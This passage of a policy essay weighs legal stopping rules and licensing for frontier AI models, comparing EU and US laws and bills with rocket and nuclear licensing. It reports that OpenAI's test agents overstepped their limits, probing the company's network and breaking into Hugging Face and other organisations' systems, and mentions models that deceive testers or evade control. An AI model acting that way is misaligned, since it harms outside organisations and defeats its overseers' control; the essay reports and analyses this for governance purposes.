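This makes comparisons between developers unreliable. Suppose two companies' agents each carry out 100 unauthorised acts in a year. One company searches thoroughly and finds 80, while the other barely looks and finds five. The careless company appears sixteen times safer. OpenAI's long list of incidents may therefore reflect worse safety, a more thorough search, or both. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for them.

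Outside reviewers help, but so far OpenAI has set the terms on which they work. The METR and Redwood investigators say that, apart from what their report notes, OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. However, they studied the agents' behavior between late June and mid-July, so they did not cover the warnings in May, and they were not asked to judge the managers who let the tests continue. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought OpenAI's conditions were too restrictive for the company to take credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators have, and a law requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

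METR has called for independent researchers to investigate more deeply whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last such warning.

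The assessments that OpenAI announced in November go further than the six-day visit. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, and OpenAI says this access will let them find failures it did not anticipate. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developer. But it may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Inc. Russia.

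California's lawsuit could give outsiders information that OpenAI would not volunteer, because a court can order a company to produce documents. The state cites at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests without adequate protection and of misleading consumers about safety. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and objects that the suit singles it out for a problem all large developers share. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support that objection, but they don't rebut the charge about OpenAI's own tests. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models. If the state wins, OpenAI will be under an outside limit, but only because its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

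## Stopping rules written into law

California's lawsuit came after the break-ins, whereas a stopping rule is meant to apply before any harm is done. The table compares the main European and American laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | What triggers a stop | Who decides | What can stop | Stage | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A breach of duties, or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | Supply of the model in the EU | On the market | Powers since 2 August 2026 |
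| EU code of practice | Risk above the developer's own limit | The developer | Development, release or use | All | For companies that signed |
| California SB 53 | None set by the state | The developer | Nothing by state order | None | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None set by the state | The developer | Nothing by state order | None | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None set by the state | The developer | Nothing by state order | None | Audits from 2028 |
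| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use | All | No, a House bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | An incident outside structured testing | Homeland Security Department | Systems offered to others | After release | No, a House bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk from three causes | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Release or use | Mainly release | No, a private draft |

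### The laws already passed

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, demand further safeguards if it has a serious and substantiated concern, and restrict the model's supply in the EU or have it withdrawn. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

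The Commission doesn't have to show that a disaster is about to happen, so a well-supported estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance might be enough. The Act also lets a developer offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding, which would turn the company's own promise into an outside limit.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, though Meta declined to. Signatories decide beforehand which systemic risks they will accept, allow a safety margin, and develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. The chief executive in the opening example would have to compare a one-in-a-thousand risk with a limit the company had already written down. This is close to a full stopping rule, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the company proposes its own limit, and a lax one would stop nothing unless the Commission objected.

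California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework contains a promise to pause, breaking it is therefore illegal. But the developer can delete the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause nearly eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

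New York came closer to a stopping rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and left duties to publish and report. Illinois will add annual outside audits from 2028, according to Tam, but the auditors will check whether a developer follows its rules and cannot halt a model.

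### Can an "imminent" trigger catch a one-in-a-thousand risk?

Anthropic's draft bill would create a power to suspend a model, but three parties would normally have to agree before anyone used it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters summary of Politico's reporting, describes the steps. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would examine its models periodically. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it.

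The judge would need to find a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An accident in a hospital that relied on a model's advice would not count, even if it killed more than 50 patients.

Lawyers often call a harm imminent when it is likely to happen very soon. A judge who read the draft that way would allow the release in the opening example, because the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000. If that risk were spread evenly over a year of use, the chance in any one month would be about 1 in 12,000.

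A judge could instead ask whether the risk is imminent, even if the harm is unlikely. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers faces an imminent risk, though he will probably survive. With a thousand chambers, the risk would be just as immediate but much smaller, and the judge would have to decide whether it was large enough to count.

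The wording of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, favours this second reading. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on much the same scale. California's definition, which CounselStack reproduces, also uses "foreseeable and material". The word "material" makes the size of the risk matter, but the bill puts no number on it. An official could reasonably call a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths material and the same risk of $1 billion in damage immaterial, or could call both too unlikely to be material.

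An "imminent" trigger might therefore apply to a one-in-a-thousand risk, but nobody could rely on that. A developer's lawyers would argue for the first reading, and the government would have to win the argument as the rival's release date approached.

### Triggers that need no probability

Officials can check some conditions without estimating the chance of a disaster. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested three: the developer did not publish the required reports, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator did not get enough time or access. An agency could then seek to bar further releases until the developer corrected the problem. A developer like the one in the opening example could still pass all three checks, because it tested properly and found nothing.

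The framework's fourth condition was that the developer or its evaluator had found a "significant" risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The framework mentioned "imminent" risks only as cases in which the government might act faster, for instance through a temporary remedy before a court had ruled. According to Politico, the draft bill makes imminence a condition for any halt. The framework also covered automated AI research that speeds up the other dangers, but the draft's three causes do not include it.

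Legislators can also use a capability as the trigger, as the early company policies did. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Testers can look for these abilities before anyone is hurt. But OpenAI's agents have already broken into secured systems, and Anthropic says its models are speeding up its research. If any one ability were enough, the bill would cover models that exist today, which its opponents would call far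 too broad.

### The case for a narrow trigger

Anthropic argues for narrow powers because it distrusts the officials who would hold them. Its framework warns of "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power" and suggests that an agency should have to go to court, should not act on its own assessment of risk, and should treat equally capable models alike. The company has particular reasons for caution, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. An official with a vague power to stop dangerous models could use it against a company the president dislikes.

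Requiring several parties to agree before stopping a model also reduces false alarms, but it lets more dangerous models through. Suppose the evaluator, the department and the judge each mistake a safe model for a dangerous one a fifth of the time, and miss a dangerous one equally often. If their errors are independent, all three will agree to stop a safe model less than once in a hundred times, but they will agree to stop a dangerous one only about half the time.

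Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the size of the disaster. Under the earlier figures, a needless delay costs the company $20 billion and the largest catastrophe costs society $50 trillion, so missing one such catastrophe costs as much as 2,500 needless delays. But a single needless delay would cost twenty times as much as a disaster that does $1 billion in damage. A narrow trigger therefore suits smaller catastrophes, while the largest ones justify a much looser trigger. Both bills, however, apply the same standard of proof to a $1 billion cyberattack and to a pandemic.

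Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The biggest difference is what happens while people are still arguing. Under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until the department has persuaded a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could stop it first:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
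2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a new finding.
4. A court can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until that stage, courts can hear only constitutional challenges.

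The FRONTIER Act also covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons and a model doing something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. The texts therefore support Bullock's verdict, at least on the power to stop a model. Someone who fears a hostile administration more than a reckless developer might still prefer the weaker bill.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether each company's safeguards made the benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. This test weighs both probability and severity, so a developer could fail it because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous disaster. But failing would not stop the model. The developer would have to explain its response and publish the findings, and the evaluator would refer the case to the Secretary only if the risk was also imminent.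 Later regulations could require developers to correct some failures.

The fines may also be too small to deter developers on their own. Defying an emergency order would cost a developer up to $10 million a day per violation, or about $3.7 billion a year for a single continuing violation. A company that expected to gain $20 billion from a release could afford that. Its executives would probably worry more about the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

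### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI was testing the models internally when they attacked Hugging Face. The lawyer Huijts concludes that the EU AI Act generally excludes internal research models and testing before a model reaches the market, so incidents of this kind may fall outside it. The code of practice also covers development, but only for companies that have signed it.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). Each of these limits would probably have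 excluded the Hugging Face attack.

One reason to exempt tests is that companies might test less if a test that went badly could lead to a shutdown. Developers discover dangerous abilities by trying to elicit them, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. But regulators could protect testing without exempting it, for example by allowing any experiment inside the test environment and ordering a stop once a model gets out.

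The FRONTIER Act would cover internal models. Large developers would report to the Commerce Department every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use, much as they already must report to California. The licensed evaluators would also examine internal use, and the Secretary could suspend that use or stop development.

These powers might not have prevented the July attack. The bill would require companies to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours, whatever the damage, so OpenAI might have had to file a report when its agents probed its internal network on 27 June. Commerce would then have known by 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. But the staff on call thought the test could continue, so they might have seen nothing to report. The Secretary would also have needed evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk to stop the model, and neither the June probing nor the July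 attack caused harm near that scale.

### The bills after the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a presidential veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

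The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

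The federal proposals differ partly on state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's new outline would override only weaker state laws. Anthropic's draft would also displace some state rules. The company's June framework supported this only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's own measures.

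The power to stop models has been another obstacle. In July, three leading senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl. The dispute was reportedly over whether the Commerce Department should have a continuing power to seek injunctions or developers should only have to disclose risks.

### Will a government enforce its own rule?

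A government may pass a stopping rule and then not use it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government will then want to protect them, so its policy is time-inconsistent. The builders foresee this and ignore the announcement.

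A developer can put a government in the same position. Suppose the law allows the government to suspend any model that lacks a safeguard costing $2 billion. Without the safeguard, the expected harm to the public is $10 billion. By the time officials find out, hospitals, banks and the armed forces rely on the model, and suspending it would cost them $30 billion, so the government loses less by leaving it in use. A developer that expects this doesn't buy the safeguard, and the public bears the risk. If the developer had been certain that the government would suspend the model, it would have bought the safeguard, and no suspension would have been needed.

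A government that expects many such cases has a reason to enforce the rule in the first one, even if doing so does more harm than good in that case, so that other developers expect it to be enforced against them too. It can also make a halt less disruptive by keeping suspensions short or ensuring that hospitals and the armed forces can switch to another model. Kydland and Prescott recommended making rules slow and difficult to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after a two-year delay.

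The FRONTIER Act would do little to solve this problem, because the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order but never has to, even after an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk and refers it within the required 72 hours. Anthropic's draft likewise lets the department decide whether to go to court. Congress could require the Secretary to act on certain findings, or at least to publish the reasons for not acting. According to AP, Donald Trump regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, so dependence is a realistic worry even when no hospital would lose a service.

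### The suspension of June 2026

The clearest American case of a government stopping a frontier model is from June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

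Tech Policy Press reports that the US government had used Anthropic's technology for missions in Venezuela and Iran before declaring the company a "supply chain risk". So a government can act against a company it has depended on. But Anthropic had been suing the Pentagon since March, and the administration might have been gentler with a company it was friendly with.

No stopping rule specified for Anthropic what would lead to a suspension or what would end it. The department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and never published the order. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Six days later, officials had still given no explanation, and a bipartisan group of House members wrote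 to ask whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan 2026, Washington Post). Amodei reportedly called the concern vague and said it came from a misunderstanding, but maintained that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology (The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review*, 2026).

The government may have been right about the danger, but outsiders can't tell. The suspension shows that officials can stop a frontier model within a day or so, without a new law. It did much less to make developers careful beforehand, because a company can't prepare for a condition nobody has told it about. The Miami Herald reported that by 18 June, after the suspension had begun, the White House and Anthropic had started drafting a joint framework for assessing risks.

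The FRONTIER Act would have let the Secretary act just as quickly, but would have required the Secretary to give the developer a reason and conditions for lifting the order, and to send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic's draft would have required the department to persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid any official, including the president, to restrict a model by other means because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping the technology from foreigners.

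### Spaceflight and the promise to wait

Congress made the opposite kind of commitment for commercial spaceflight. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing most safety rules to protect people on board private spacecraft. The agency may restrict a design or practice for their safety only after it has caused a serious or fatal injury on a commercial flight, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The agency still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, and passengers must confirm in writing that they understand the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

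Congress passed the ban for much the same reason that some people want to wait before regulating AI. The industry was young, and rules written before anyone had flown passengers might have locked in the wrong designs. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress extended it to 2015. In October 2014, a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed a pilot, and a year later Congress extended the ban by eight years, to 2023. After some shorter extensions, Congress extended it to January 2028.

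The extensions have a reasonable defence. Companies flew far fewer passengers than Congress had expected, so by 2012 there was little experience to learn from. Passengers also choose to take the risk, and one crash kills only a few people. An AI catastrophe would kill many people who had not chosen the risk, so the ban is a poor model for AI policy. But it shows that promises to regulate later can be unreliable, since Congress has repeatedly postponed the ban's end date as it approached. Even when the ban ends, the FAA will only be allowed to start proposing rules, which could take years to come into force. If Congress wanted to wait before limiting AI developers, it could avoid these delays by passing the limits now and having them take effect on a fixed date unless it voted to stop them.

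## Licensing: permission before training or release

Under the stopping rules in these bills, a developer may go ahead until an official or a judge intervenes. Under a licensing rule, the developer may not begin until it has approval, so it must wait if officials are slow, short of staff or undecided. Licensing also eases the enforcement problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model.

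The United States already licenses private companies that expose strangers to a small risk of death. A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket, and the agency sets a numerical limit on the risk to the public.

### How a launch licence measures risk

Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations has governed all launch licensing since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a launch may cause at most 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties among the uninvolved public. That is an average of one death or serious injury per 10,000 launches.

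A second limit protects people who live near the launch site, because one person's risk can be high even when the total is small. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) set this limit at one in a million per launch for each hazard. Part 450 keeps the one-in-a-million figure for any individual.

The total includes the risks from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves, as it did under the earlier rule that LegalFix reproduces. For debris, the applicant simulates the ways the rocket could go off course and estimates how likely each one is. It then works out how the rocket would break up, where the pieces would land and how many people would be there. In simplified form, for one part of the flight:

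- Risk to one person = *p* × *a* ÷ *A*
- Expected casualties = *N* × *p* × *a* ÷ *A*

Here *p* is the probability of a failure, *a* is the total area in which fragments would injure someone, *A* is the area over which they might fall, and *N* is the number of people in it.

Suppose a rocket has a 2 per cent chance of failing over a thinly populated region. Its fragments would endanger 0.002 square kilometres within a 1,000-square-kilometre zone where 1,000 people live. Each resident's risk is one in 25 million, and the expected number of casualties is 0.00004, which is 40 per cent of the limit. If 5,000 people lived there, the expected number would be twice the limit, and the company would have to choose another route, wait for better winds or move people out of the area. The company repeats the calculation for every part of the flight and every hazard, and adds up the results.

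The collective limit applies to each launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and expects as many as 4,288 over the next ten years, according to Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. Even if all 4,288 reached the limit, the expected number of casualties for the decade would be about 0.4.

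### What happens when a company launches anyway

In December 2020 SpaceX planned to test a prototype of its Starship rocket in Texas. The company's own analysis showed that the risk from distant blast waves would exceed the limit (Eleazer, *Putting the SpaceX-FAA dispute in context*). SpaceX asked for a waiver, and the FAA refused. The company launched anyway on 9 December (Levin and Bachman, 2021, *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball*).

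The rocket exploded on landing but hurt nobody. The FAA still made SpaceX investigate, and suspended all testing at the site that could affect public safety until it had approved the company's corrective actions, according to SpaceNews. SpaceX flew its next prototype on 2 February 2021, eight weeks after the explosion.

SpaceX launched after calculating a figure above the limit and failing to get an exception, so the breach was clear even though the flight did no harm, and the FAA didn't have to argue about whether the launch had been dangerous. But the licence could not physically prevent the launch. A launch is over in minutes, whereas a developer that published a model's weights without permission could not take them back.

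The agency can also send observers to the factories and test sites of licensees and their contractors, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It can suspend or revoke a licence if a company substantially fails to comply, according to LegalFix's *Authority to modify, suspend or revoke*. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Emergency orders* (2026), it can stop a licensed launch immediately, without first persuading a judge, which Anthropic's draft would require.

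A launch company has much more to fear from losing permission to fly than from the FAA's fines. The FAA (2024) proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for alleged breaches in two launches in 2023.

### What rockets have that AI models lack

The launch calculation works because engineers understand most of what goes into it. They know the physics of falling fragments, can use census data to find where people live, and can roughly estimate how often rockets fail from thousands of past launches. New rockets have failed more often than formal assessments predicted, but such an error might make the risk estimate several times too low, not a million times. The danger also ends when the debris lands, and nobody is deliberately steering it towards people.

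An AI model's risk depends on what its users try to do with it, how well potential victims defend themselves, and what the model does when it meets a situation its developer never tested. None of these has a known frequency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of plans for federal oversight, points out that evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and a body of certified assessors do not exist yet. It warns that Congress could override state laws immediately, leaving the country with neither state nor federal rules for the years it would take to develop the methods.

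Copying the launch limit would not solve this. To stay within 0.0001 expected casualties, a developer would have to show that the probability of a disaster was below one in 500,000 if it would harm 50 people, or below one in ten billion if it would kill a million. The release in the opening example, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, could carry ten million times the permitted risk if the disaster killed a million people. Even the one-in-500,000 figure would take about 1.5 million releases without such a disaster to support, by the rule of three. A society might reasonably set a higher limit for a more useful technology, but a regulator would still need a way to tell whether a model met it.

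Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because regulators had to license reactors before they had seen many accidents. Engineers estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core by listing the combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it, and multiplying the probabilities of the failures in each combination. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one such accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark. Power reactors worldwide have had at least five severe meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. Many of those reactors never had to meet the American benchmark, so the estimates were roughly the right size. But the method depends on knowing how often each part fails, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for a model that might deceive its testers.

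### Licences for AI models

The Trump administration has so far chosen voluntary reviews. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are capable enough to qualify. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Although there was no licensing system, the Commerce Department used export controls ten days later to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

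In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators complained about the uncertainty and asked what process and standards the administration uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

The American AI Security Act would make reviews compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have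 to carry out its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

In the opening example, the NSA would spend a month or two testing whether the model could help with biological weapons, which the company's own testers had not found but could not rule out. If the NSA found nothing either, it would have to decide what to recommend given the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance. If it did not finish in time, the release could go ahead. The bill is therefore a licence with a time limit, after which it works more like a stopping rule. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it does not cover internal testing.

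In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different reviewer, according to TechCentral: a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. At first, developers would volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release. Models would have to pass before deployment in the United States "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust". The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

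Starting with voluntary reviews is sensible while reliable tests are lacking, because the body could improve its methods before a failed test could block a release. But someone has to decide when the protocol is good enough to make reviews compulsory, and developers would have reason to keep finding faults in it. The compulsory phase could be delayed for years, as rules on passenger safety in spaceflight have been. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

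In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a weaker kind of licence, which would withhold government contracts from large developers whose models fail a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This would have much less effect on companies without large federal contracts. A stricter bill introduced in Congress in 2024, summarised in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created a federal review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, but it never passed.

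None of these plans requires permission to train. Staged approval of the kind Belfield sketched would require a developer to apply before a training run above a certain amount of computing power. The regulator might approve only part of the run, for example up to half the planned computing. The developer would then stop and test the model, and continue if the results were acceptable. It would need further approval to use the finished model internally, and again to release it.

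Only this design covers all three moments at which a developer accepts risk. The regulator would have the least information at its first decision, because the model could not be tested before it was trained. It could still judge the developer's security, testing plans and results from smaller models. Later decisions would rest on better evidence but come after the developer had spent more money. American nuclear regulators faced the same difficulty when they issued separate permits to build and run a plant, because they might have to reject a plant after its owner had spent billions. Since 1989 they have also offered a single licence that covers both.

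| Design | Permission needed before | If the reviewer has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| US launch licence | Launch | The company waits |
| June executive order | Nothing | The developer may release |
| American AI Security Act | First release, or release after a substantial modification | The developer may release after the deadline |
| Hassabis's body, first phase | Nothing | The developer may release |
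| Hassabis's body, second phase | Deployment in the United States | The developer waits |
| Staged approval | Each part of training, internal use and release | The developer waits |

### How much risk must a 30-day delay remove?

A review delays training or release even when it finds nothing wrong. If the delay causes a loss of *L* and a catastrophe would cause a loss of *D*, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than *L* ÷ *D*.

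In the earlier example, releasing immediately rather than after months of safety work was worth $20 billion to the company, or $100 billion counting customers' benefits too. If the safety work took 200 days and the cost of delay built up evenly, a 30-day delay would cost $3 billion or $15 billion. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe would have to fall to justify that cost.

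| Loss from the catastrophe | If 30 days cost $3 billion | If 30 days cost $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Impossible | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 3 | 15 |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths at $10 million each) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| $50 trillion | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The risk of catastrophe in the opening example is one in a thousand. If the delay costs $15 billion and the catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the review has to remove at least 30 per cent of that risk to justify the delay. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, even removing all of the risk would not justify it.

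A licence also delays safe models. Suppose only one model in ten carries the one-in-a-thousand risk of a $50 trillion loss and the others carry none. The average review could then prevent at most $5 billion in expected harm, so at the lower cost of $3 billion it would have to remove 60 per cent of the risk to break even. If only one model in twenty were dangerous, reviewing them all would cost more than it could save. This is a good reason to screen models first with a quick test, as the NSA is supposed to do under the executive order, and hold back only those that might be dangerous.

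Delay achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time to find a flaw in the model or fix vulnerable software. Under the American AI Security Act, an overworked NSA could let 60 days pass without finishing its review, and the public would have put up with the delay for little benefit. If five developers each released a model every three months, the agency would have 20 reviews a year. If each review took 60 days, three or four would be under way at any time, before counting modified models.

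The cost might also be lower than the table suggests. A developer could submit a nearly finished model while completing its own tests, so a 30-day review might delay the release by only a week. Some of what a company loses is also gained by a rival when customers switch, and fewer customers would switch if the rule delayed both companies.

Experience with rocket licensing suggests that the official deadline can understate the wait. The FAA has 180 days to decide on an application after accepting it. But an FAA committee of industry and government members complained in the *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) that companies go through a long and opaque process before they can apply. The committee also described late and inconsistent feedback and excessive demands for documents. An AI regulator could likewise meet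 a 30-day deadline on paper by deciding that an application was not yet complete.

### Too much power over too many uses

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes both licensing and leaving the industry alone. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that one licensing body could hardly understand them all. He also expects the AI industry and groups hostile to AI to put political pressure on that body. He argues that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that the whole economy will use.

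The point about scope is strong against a licence that covers every harm AI might do, from bad medical advice to lost jobs, but weaker against one limited to a few catastrophic risks. The FAA can apply its limit on casualties without judging whether a satellite is a good investment, and the American AI Security Act lists only cyberattacks and three kinds of weapon. But that narrow list leaves out a model that escapes its developer's control.

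Ball's worry about power is harder to answer. Since American officials can already suspend a model, published criteria would at least give a developer a standard to hold them to. However, a company that needs approval for every release must always stay on good terms with the agency. Officials who disliked the company could delay approving its model without having to invent a reason to suspend it. Letting a release go ahead when the government misses its deadline protects companies against this, but it also lets some unexamined models through.

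Ball would instead have the federal government require transparency and fund its own testing, while private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research check developers' safety claims. These inspectors would spread power more widely and could probably hire experts faster than an agency, but they could not stop a release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) accepts that responsible companies cooperated voluntarily after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warns that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

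### Expertise and capture

An agency that doesn't understand the models could refuse safe ones and approve dangerous ones. The government has some experience, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, CNA reports. The NSA's long experience with computer attacks makes it a natural reviewer of cyber risks, but it is a less obvious choice for biological risks. It would need help from other agencies, and would still have to hire from the companies it reviews or compete with their salaries.

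That dependence can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In aviation, for example, Boeing helped certify its own 737 MAX. Under Hassabis's plan, the companies would pay for the body that reviews them, so he wants independent experts to hold a majority on its board. Companies can also influence the rules before there is a regulator. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the White House reportedly edited the June order to address industry concerns.

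The launch committee's recommendations show how hard it is to tell regulatory capture from useful advice. Its requests for faster answers and a clear way to settle technical disputes could help companies without endangering anyone. It also asked the FAA to keep reviewing its risk thresholds, regulate "only to the extent that safety requires", count only "reasonably likely" sources of uncertainty, and exempt re-entry vehicles from one of the rules on high-consequence events. These changes might remove needless work or weaken protection.

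A numerical limit makes regulatory capture easier to see. A space company that wants to expose the public to twice the risk has to ask for a higher limit, and the FAA has to justify it. If an AI licence required only that a model be "acceptably safe", the regulator could gradually accept weaker evidence without changing the rule's wording.

### Speech and foreign models

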